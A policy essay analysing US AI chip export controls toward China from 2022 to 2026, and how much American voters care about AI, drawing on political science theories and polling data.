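Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, introduced the term "securitization" in the 1990s and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A politician securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state, and asking for measures that normal politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so a person can think both that politicians have securitized AI and that China is dangerous.

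Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, tied AI policy to foreign policy when he opened a hearing on December 3, 2026. He said there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He said the race was "not simply about market share" but about preserving American sovereignty and dominance "for generations to come". He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

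If securitization explains AI policy, we should expect security officials to make the decisions, rules to skip the usual steps, and security to override ordinary interests such as company revenue whenever they conflict. The Commerce Department can put chip rules into force before the public has commented on them, but this is weak evidence about AI because Congress gave it that freedom for export controls in general. Whether security overrides company revenue is a better test.

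The theory does not predict which exceptional measure a government will choose. Two officials can cite the same threat, one to ask for a ban on chip sales and the other for an exemption from environmental rules.

### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a leader as playing two games at once, bargaining both with a foreign government and with the legislators, companies and voters at home who have to accept the result. In Putnam's terms, a country's "win-set" is the set of deals that people at home would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

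Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chip offers to China run from 0 (no chips) to 10 (the best chips). Xi will ease exports of rare earth minerals in return for an offer of at least 4, and Trump's supporters will tolerate anything up to 6, so any deal from 4 to 6 is possible. If Congress caps the offer at 3, no deal is possible. But if Xi was bluffing and would settle for 2, the cap helps Trump, who can truthfully say he can't offer more than 3.

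Under this theory, chip rules would change with the state of trade talks, and a president who can loosen them alone would offer China more than one who needs a vote in Congress. A deal can also fail in China after the US government has agreed to it, because Xi must satisfy domestic interests as well.

The race-to-superintelligence framing leads to a simpler prediction, that a leader who thinks computing power will soon give one country lasting dominance will refuse to sell it to a rival.

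### Biden's controls

Biden's policy mostly fits that prediction. Three weeks before the controls of October 7, 2022, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department gave narrower reasons for the controls, saying China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

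The main competing goal was revenue. In August 2022, Nvidia warned that new license requirements could cost it $400 million in quarterly sales. It could no longer sell its best chips to China, but it kept part of the market because the controls applied only above certain levels of performance. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the A800, to stay below those levels. When the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, the company designed another, the H20. Biden's officials were therefore denying China the best chips while allowing it weaker ones, which a government could do for ordinary military reasons without expecting superintelligence.

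In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced import limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. The Wire China attributes the rule partly to a reported wish to secure a lead over China in AGI.

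The White House also had commercial reasons. In a fact sheet published with the rule, it said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

Chip companies objected to losing sales, as did many countries to the limits they faced. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have held back American innovation and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, promoting investment deals that included AI data centers. The United States gave up a tool for stopping smuggling in order to sell more to other countries and stay on better terms with them. The decision did not give China any new right to buy chips.

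### From the H20 to the H200

The sharpest reversal took place within the Trump administration. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

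China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets in April, and American manufacturers needed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the trade deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. Lutnick also argued that selling China a fairly weak chip would keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Nothing suggests that Trump or his advisers had changed their minds about superintelligence between April and July.

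This is good but not conclusive evidence for the two-level game, because Jensen Huang had also lobbied Trump in person, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. Whichever motive mattered most, it outweighed a security concern that officials had called serious in April. That counts against the prediction that security takes priority over revenue when the two conflict.

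The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, just over a week after the H20 reversal. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the third, the administration told agencies to export complete packages of American AI to allies. It also called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", and suggested using location checks to catch smuggled chips. An official could cite the plan to justify approving or refusing a sale, depending on how advanced the chips and how dangerous the buyer seemed.

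Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Afterward he said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, according to ABC News. On December 8 he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. He promised the decision would protect national security, create jobs and "keep America's lead in AI". The government's share of the proceeds rose to 25%, which he called a tariff.

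The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure, total processing performance (TPP), scoring 15,832 against 2,368. In eight months, the government had gone from blocking the weaker chip to approving the stronger one. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Security officials were making the decisions, as securitization predicts, but they did not block the sales.

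The US government granted licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China in May 2026, but in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licenses had not attracted much interest. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, pointed to continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

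Something similar had happened with the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed security risks in the chip, and the large orders the company hoped for never came. American beliefs alone don't explain this outcome, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and that goal limited what Trump's offers were worth to Xi.

### How the race argument supports both denial and sale

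Biden's officials wanted the world's AI to run on American "rails" and restricted exports. David Sacks, whom Transformer quotes as wanting the world to run on "the American technology stack", had a similar goal but favored more exports.

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Chuck Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Roll Call reported that industry groups were lobbying against the chip bills Schumer supported by arguing that the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also used Sacks's phrase, but in support of tighter enforcement. After the Megaspeed scandal broke, he wrote to Nvidia about its compliance with export law and said he wanted America to remain "a global leader in the AI stack", according to the committee's *Chairman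 Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

Much of this disagreement depends on what Chinese companies would do without American chips. Suppose they want 100 chips and Chinese factories can make 30. If Nvidia sells them 50, they have 80, and the Chinese factories still sell all 30 of theirs. The sale speeds up Chinese AI without holding back Chinese chipmaking. If the factories could make all 100, the same sale would take orders for 50 chips away from them and give Chinese AI companies no more computing power than they would have had without it.

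China's position is closer to the first example, if the low estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites is right. That favors denying China chips for now. Sacks argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Over ten years he could be right, because developers who learn Nvidia's software are slow to leave it. But China had set out to become self-reliant in chips anyway, and its companies bought very few H200s. The argument for selling is stronger for countries such as Saudi Arabia, which have no chip industry to protect.

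People can also want to keep chips from China without wanting to win a race. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that "unlimited development" of AI had to be reined in and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She would slow AI at home and still refuse to sell China the chips, so her support for export controls doesn't show whether she sees AI as a race to superintelligence.

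### The advisory on distillation

Refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies does not stop them from training their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the purpose is to build a competitor.

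A company's lawyers normally deal with customers who break its terms of service. The agencies made this a matter of national security by issuing a joint advisory, which is what securitization theory predicts. The measure was mild, since an advisory is a warning that names those involved and carries no penalty. The state visit went ahead, and the two governments agreed that month on a channel for AI incidents.

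It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls will protect less of the American lead than their supporters hope.

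### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

Federal prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips, helped divert American AI technology to China, which the company denies, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The government's response to Megaspeed is more informative about policy than the affair that got the headlines. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily, and that the department had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting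 Megaspeed sooner.

An administration that thought chips would decide the world's future would have had strong reason to send that letter. The explanation could be innocent, since investigators sometimes keep quiet to avoid warning a suspect, and the department may simply have been slow. Still, enforcing export rules takes staff and annoys an important company, while talking about a race does neither.

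On December 1, Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from two House committees in private. Gregory Meeks said afterward that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia sold the chips to computer makers, and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

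Huang also defended selling older chips to China wherever the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable", though it was also Trump's policy. Trump had phoned Huang twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. A White House spokesman said the administration had been consistent, because "America's most advanced chips must go to U.S. SI innovators". That statement is accurate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips but omits the H200.

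### The rules and bills as of December 2026

As Congress prepared to investigate, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to target Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

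Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 760 H200 chips. That is tiny compared with the largest AI data centers, which hold hundreds of thousands. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

The same rule formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, 18 months after the department stopped enforcing it. But the new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some sales to American companies there. The department cited the risk that the chips would be diverted. Biden's rule would have limited imports by all five countries, so Trump's officials restored a small part of the policy they had abandoned.

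By December 9, Congress was on track to pass three bills as part of the annual defense bill:

- The **AI Overwatch Act**, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, contains the temporary ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to carry a way of tracking their location, and exporters to report any that go astray. A House committee approved a version in March by 42 votes to 0.
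- The **MATCH Act** would press allied countries to stop selling China equipment for making chips, and would apply American controls to their companies if they refused.

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, so US lawmakers have to weigh competition with China against relations with an ally. Beijing objects to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its complaint in July.

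A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Members of Congress were already talking about a race with China then, so that alone can't explain why the new bills did better. The Business Times credits the scandal, but it explains only part of the difference, because Republicans had agreed by September to put the Chip Security and MATCH bills into a package of amendments to the defense bill. Still, Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, did not signal his support until the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

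Voters seem to agree with Congress. In a survey published by the Ronald Reagan Institute on the same day, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks claimed that more than 60% opposed sending China the best chips. He may have been thinking of a different question, in which 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI over letting American companies sell abroad.

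In Putnam's terms, Congress is about to shrink Trump's win-set, but perhaps not by much. Trump had already said that the H200 deal did not include Blackwell. A ban on Blackwell-class chips would stop him or his officials from changing their minds, but would apparently leave him free to keep licensing the H200.

### How well the race predicts chip policy

| Date | Decision | China's access to chips | Main competing goals | What prevailed |
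|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad controls | Tighter | Chip companies' revenue | Denial, except for weaker chips |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Tighter, through third countries | Exports and relations with partners | Denial |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Nvidia's revenue | Denial |
| May 2025 | End of the diffusion rule | Looser, through third countries | Exports and relations with partners | The competing goals |
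| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licenses | Looser | Rare earths, revenue, the technology stack | The competing goals |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales | Looser | Trade talks, revenue, the technology stack | The competing goals |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Tighter | Chip and cloud companies' revenue | Denial, after a scandal |

Biden tightened the controls in both of his decisions in the table and in his 2023 and 2024 changes. Trump loosened them in three of his five decisions, though his administration talked throughout about winning the race. So a forecaster could not have predicted a president's decisions on chips just from his talk of a race with China.

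Knowing what the president's advisers believed about AGI would have helped more. Biden's officials took AGI seriously and mostly denied China chips, while Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and his administration mostly allowed sales. This weakly supports the prediction that believers in the race will deny the rival chips. There are only two administrations to compare, they also disagreed about allies, tariffs and regulation, and Biden's first controls came before his officials became much more worried about AGI. The trade talks can also explain why Trump's team blocked sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which beliefs about AGI can't.

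Rivalry with China is why chips are on the agenda at all. Without it, no president would discuss processors at a summit, and Congress would not be writing chip rules into a defense bill. But the goals that took priority over denying chips to China were also mostly about other countries. Trump wanted rare earths from China, investment deals in the Gulf and a larger share of the world's AI market. Foreign policy therefore largely drives decisions about chips, but it does not always lead to denial. What the president currently wants from Beijing, and whether Congress has left him free to trade chips for it, would be better guides to the next decision than the rivalry itself.

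## What salience is, and how much voters care about AI

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they judge politicians and vote. It differs from opinion, which is the side they take, and from intensity, which is how strongly they feel. For example, someone can detest AI and still choose a senator entirely on grocery prices. Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. Trump approved H200 sales anyway, which carried little electoral risk if few people base their votes on chip licenses.

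Suppose 70% of voters favor a rule on AI testing and 30% oppose it, but only 2% will choose a candidate based on it. If that 2% splits the way everyone else does, a candidate who backs the rule attracts 1.4% of the electorate and repels 0.6%, a net gain of 0.8 points. A second rule, on data centers, has only 55% support, but 20% of voters will choose a candidate based on it. Backing that rule attracts 11% and repels 9%, a net gain of 2 points, which is two and a half times the gain from the more popular rule.

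Intensity can reverse this result, because the people who base their vote on an issue may not be typical. If opponents of the data center rule feel more strongly, perhaps 32% of them will base their vote on it, compared with 10% of its supporters. Backing the rule then attracts 5.5% of the electorate and repels about 14.5%, even though most voters favor the rule.

### Who wins when few people are watching

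The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that low salience helps companies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied who shaped the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and managers generally got the rules they wanted. They understood it better than legislators and reporters did, and a politician who opposed them would win no votes. Managers had less control over the rules on executive pay, a subject that angered the public.

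For AI, the theory predicts that companies will have the most influence on technical matters such as testing standards, license reviews and government purchasing, and the least on data centers, which people can see. It also predicts that a company will lose influence when a technical issue becomes news. This fits what happened to Nvidia on the annual defense bill. Nvidia won with little public attention in 2025 and was losing a year later amid the scandal, though new evidence of smuggling also hurt it. The theory works less well when companies want opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia do on chip sales to China.

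### Why attention may not last

The economist Anthony Downs thought the public soon loses interest in most problems. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem and the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident the country can solve the problem. Next, they learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. Interest then falls as they get discouraged or bored and a newer issue comes along. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies government set up when interest was highest often survive.

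By this account, Americans in late 2026 are somewhere between becoming alarmed about AI and learning the drawbacks of slowing it. Support for a slowdown would fall as people heard about lost investment, delayed tools, or Chinese companies catching up. Supporters of regulation would therefore need to get an agency running before interest faded.

Downs thought that only some issues went through this cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, came from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and did not stay exciting for long. AI fits the second condition, but it would not fit the first if it took jobs across the economy. New models and incidents also keep it exciting, so AI could hold the public's attention for much longer than pollution did.

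### Public pressure and security policy: the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a better test than anger about data centers of whether voters can change a president's policy in a contest with a foreign rival. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. Freeze resolutions were on the ballot in ten states that year and passed in nine, with about 60% of the votes overall. The House rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202, then passed a nonbinding one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate blocked it that October, 58 to 40.

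The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the nuclear freeze, and the issue did not decide the 1984 presidential election. Polls commonly found support of 70% or more, yet Walter Mondale, the Democrat who endorsed the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. If 70% of voters favored a freeze and 59% voted for Reagan, at least 29% of voters did both. That means about half of Reagan's voters, or more, disagreed with him on the freeze.

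Reagan's policy did change. In October 1981 he had suggested that the two sides could exchange battlefield nuclear weapons without starting an all-out nuclear war. By April 1982 he was saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons, and the talks opened in June. He gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

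Scholars disagree about the cause. Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives much of the credit to the antinuclear movement, and Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also finds that protest pushed the administration toward talks. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the real change to around the start of 1984 and attributes it largely to Reagan's fear of accidental war, after a tense autumn in which some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. Others credit Reagan's military buildup, his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

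Judging by the dates, public pressure probably led Reagan to negotiate sooner but had less influence on what he agreed to. He softened his language and offered talks in spring 1982, when the freeze campaign was growing quickly and well before the war scare or Gorbachev's rise to power. By the time of the 1987 treaty the movement had faded, and the treaty needed a Soviet leader who was willing to sign. The campaign could also answer the charge that it was helping Moscow, because the freeze would have bound both sides.

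### How much voters care about AI

Polls on AI's importance give answers from about 2% to more than 70%, mostly because they ask different things.

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, are the hardest test of an issue's salience. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and McGuire noted that AI did not appear in its latest results. When Pew asked registered voters in July 2026 which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about, economic issues led the answers (Pew Research Center, *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). In a May survey by Napolitan News Service (2026), about a third of each party named the economy. But such questions can miss some of AI's influence. A person who expects AI to take their job may answer "jobs", and one who blames a data center for a power bill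 may say "prices".

Polls that offer a list of issues remind people that AI is an option but still make them choose. In a July 2026 poll for Puck (2026), 2% picked AI as the most important issue and 4% put it first or second. The 4% figure placed AI ahead of abortion and gun rights, at 2% each, and behind crime, at 8%. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes another poll, from early 2026, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. A low rank is compatible with a fast rise, because an issue that goes from 1% to 3% has tripled but is still a priority for few people.

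Polls find the most concern about AI when they ask about it alone, since respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues. In late September 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

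Fear of extinction apparently does little to make AI a voting issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. This means about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but the difference is small for a belief that should matter so much. Some people may think politicians can't prevent extinction, and others may have given the pollster a casual answer.

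Many opinions about AI may also be weak. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved, so almost everyone gave an opinion. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters two weeks earlier, offered "not sure" as an answer, and 29% chose it, while 19% approved and 52% disapproved. The samples differed, so the comparison is imperfect.

| Date | Poll or source | What people answered | Result |
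|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | YouGov | Should government regulate AI more? | 72% yes, up 15 points in a year |
| December 2025 | Fox News | How worried are you about AI? | 63% extremely or very, up 7 points in two years |
| Early 2026 | Gizmodo | How important is each of 39 issues? | 29th, but the fastest riser |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | What are your top two issues? | 6% included AI |
| July 2026 | Puck | What are your top two issues? | 4% included AI |
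| September 2026 | AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| November 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | How important is limiting data centers? | 42% very important or the most important issue |

The table paraphrases the questions. The YouGov figure comes from a compilation by Public Citizen (2026), the Fox News figure from Fox News itself, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure from Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026).

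Americans were already wary of AI in 2024, when the presidential candidates barely discussed it. Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, listened for AI in that year's Trump-Biden debate and recalled only one mention of export controls. Since then, voters' worry has grown moderately, and campaign and press attention has grown enormously. The share of voters who rank AI above other issues has probably grown too, but it was still in single digits in summer 2026. The polls don't form a single trend line, and even one pollster's series can mislead. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* notes that its question changed format in June 2025, so a jump around that date might reflect that change.

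Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional aides, similarly found that 93% expected inflation to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 6% expected AI or data centers to be.

The 2% who ranked AI first in Puck's poll can still matter in a close race. In *Trump and AI*, 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation and 12% did the reverse. If the 2% all voted on AI and split the same way, the candidate who favored safety would gain a net of about 1.3 points, provided that voters could tell which candidate that was.

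### Safety or staying ahead of China

When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and beating China, safety usually wins, but the results depend on the specific options in the question.

| Date | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Trump and Biden voters | Protect Americans from AI harms, or beat China | 48% of each group chose protection |
| March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive globally | A majority in favor |
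| April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority in favor |
| May 2026 | Trump voters who identify with MAGA | Safety, or beating China | 42% each |
| September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12% |
| September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important is each goal for the government? | Human control about 80%, competing with China just under half |

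The 2024 result comes from a Politico newsletter, *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024). The polling firm Change Research conducted the 2025 and April 2026 surveys, which Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The MAGA result comes from Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). The last row shows AP-NORC's result, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

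The September poll of likely voters is the weakest evidence on China, because it did not mention the country. "Safety" also sounds good to almost everyone, while "innovation" is vague. The Change Research questions are more useful because they included a downside. People could still have doubted that the downside was real, and agreeing to let China lead is easier in a survey than after a frightening news story.

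In Change Research's 2025 survey, majorities also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's survey, most Americans put security ahead of chip sales. Voters side with the China hawks on policies that would cost Nvidia sales, but tend to side against them on policies that would weaken safety rules at home.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies allowing it. The group also tested the race argument, warning that limits "may allow China to become the world leader in AI technology". The warning softened support for limits, but the people who wanted rapid development were still a minority.

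Other wording matters too. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The institute has argued for regulation, and a group that opposed regulation might have chosen less favorable framings. Still, even the lowest figure was a majority by more than the poll's margin of error, which was 4.2 points for a sample of 1,007 likely voters.

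The race argument works best on Republicans. In 2024, Trump and Biden voters were equally likely to choose protection from AI over beating China. By September 2026, the parties agreed on keeping AI under human control but disagreed much more about how important it is to compete with other countries. Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in every party group in 2025. In April 2026 it reported only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, which could mean Republican support had dropped below half. Only the 2026 question mentioned losing the lead to China, which might account for some of the difference.

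But Politico found that even among Trump's voters, only 13% wanted the government to stay out of AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. A Republican could therefore use the argument more easily to defend lighter rules than to defend having none.

Most voters also oppose the goal of the race to superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half said they were opposed to companies building superintelligent AI. Politicians can avoid this opposition by talking about jobs, exports or military strength instead, and most do.

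An agreement with China could in principle give voters both safety and security, as the nuclear freeze promised to do, but voters are divided by party over working with other countries. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

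### Will AI decide the 2028 election?

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he admits that this probably sounds absurd to most Americans. He calculates that the leading models will be 250 times more capable by the election if their capability keeps doubling about every four months. He expects them to cost people jobs, help criminals and make mass surveillance cheap. Most of that hasn't happened yet, but AI is already unpopular. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, 57% of voters said its harms outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

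Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, is even more confident. The day after the midterms, he wrote in *Special Edition: 2028 – The AI Election* that "we already know" AI will be the number-one issue. He cited polling in which 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choices in 2026. But voters can call many issues important, and only 4% put AI in their top two that July. Lehane also has an interest in the subject, since his essay urges candidates to campaign on more than opposition to AI.

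Job losses are the most likely way for AI to influence many more votes, and voters can respond to them without having an opinion about superintelligence. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that even a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment could be politically explosive. AI is especially good at the routine work that companies give to junior office staff, and many voters have children or relatives who hope for such careers. Leicht also expected politicians to magnify even small cases of job loss, because these would fit existing stories about rich technology executives and neglected workers.

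Democrats are already trying out the backlash against AI as a campaign theme, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She is a Democratic representative from Massachusetts and sponsors an AI bill, so she benefits from that reading of the results. Republican Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies' requests for regulation feel like a "Trojan horse" and has warned that excessive rules could give China the advantage.

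*Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) describes a survey in which 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Transformer's poll for its election series found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In Lehane's own polling, 66% supported continued AI development and only 24% favored a pause. This doesn't necessarily contradict Transformer's finding, because most of the 66% also wanted stronger safeguards, and a slowdown is milder than a pause. A candidate who promised to stop AI could lose many of the voters who think it is moving too fast.

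There are good reasons to doubt that AI will be the top issue. About a third of voters named the economy in Napolitan's open question, while 2% chose AI from Puck's list. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, but AI's share would have to grow roughly sixteenfold to match the economy's. Foreign policy and war, including the conflict with Iran, came second for both parties in the Napolitan poll, which shows how quickly an event can take up the public's attention. Over two years, people could also get used to AI or tired of hearing about it, as in Downs's cycle.

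Another reason is that an issue changes votes only if people think the parties differ on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That could change by 2028. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people's beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already line up with their party preferences, so the parties could appeal to those beliefs if they chose to fight over AI.

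Leicht's own forecast is a reason to be cautious about predictions in either direction. Before the midterms, he thought they might be "fairly quiet" on AI because politicians were still waiting to see where public opinion would settle. Campaigns then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads about data centers. He also predicted that both parties would go into 2027 convinced that they had to pass something before facing voters again, and he may yet be right about that.

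It may also be hard to tell afterward who was right. If AI puts accountants out of work and they vote against the president's party, pollsters may record them as voting on the economy. Pollsters could test this more fairly in fall 2028 by asking voters to choose from a list of issues that includes AI and jobs separately, then asking what caused any job losses. On present evidence, AI will probably matter much more to voters in 2028 than it did in 2024, but the economy is still more likely to be their top issue.

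## The race argument against state and federal AI rules

Most voters say they want stricter AI rules. Companies and politicians who oppose such rules often reply that rules slow AI companies down, that fifty different sets of state rules slow them down more, and that the delay lets China catch up or pull ahead.

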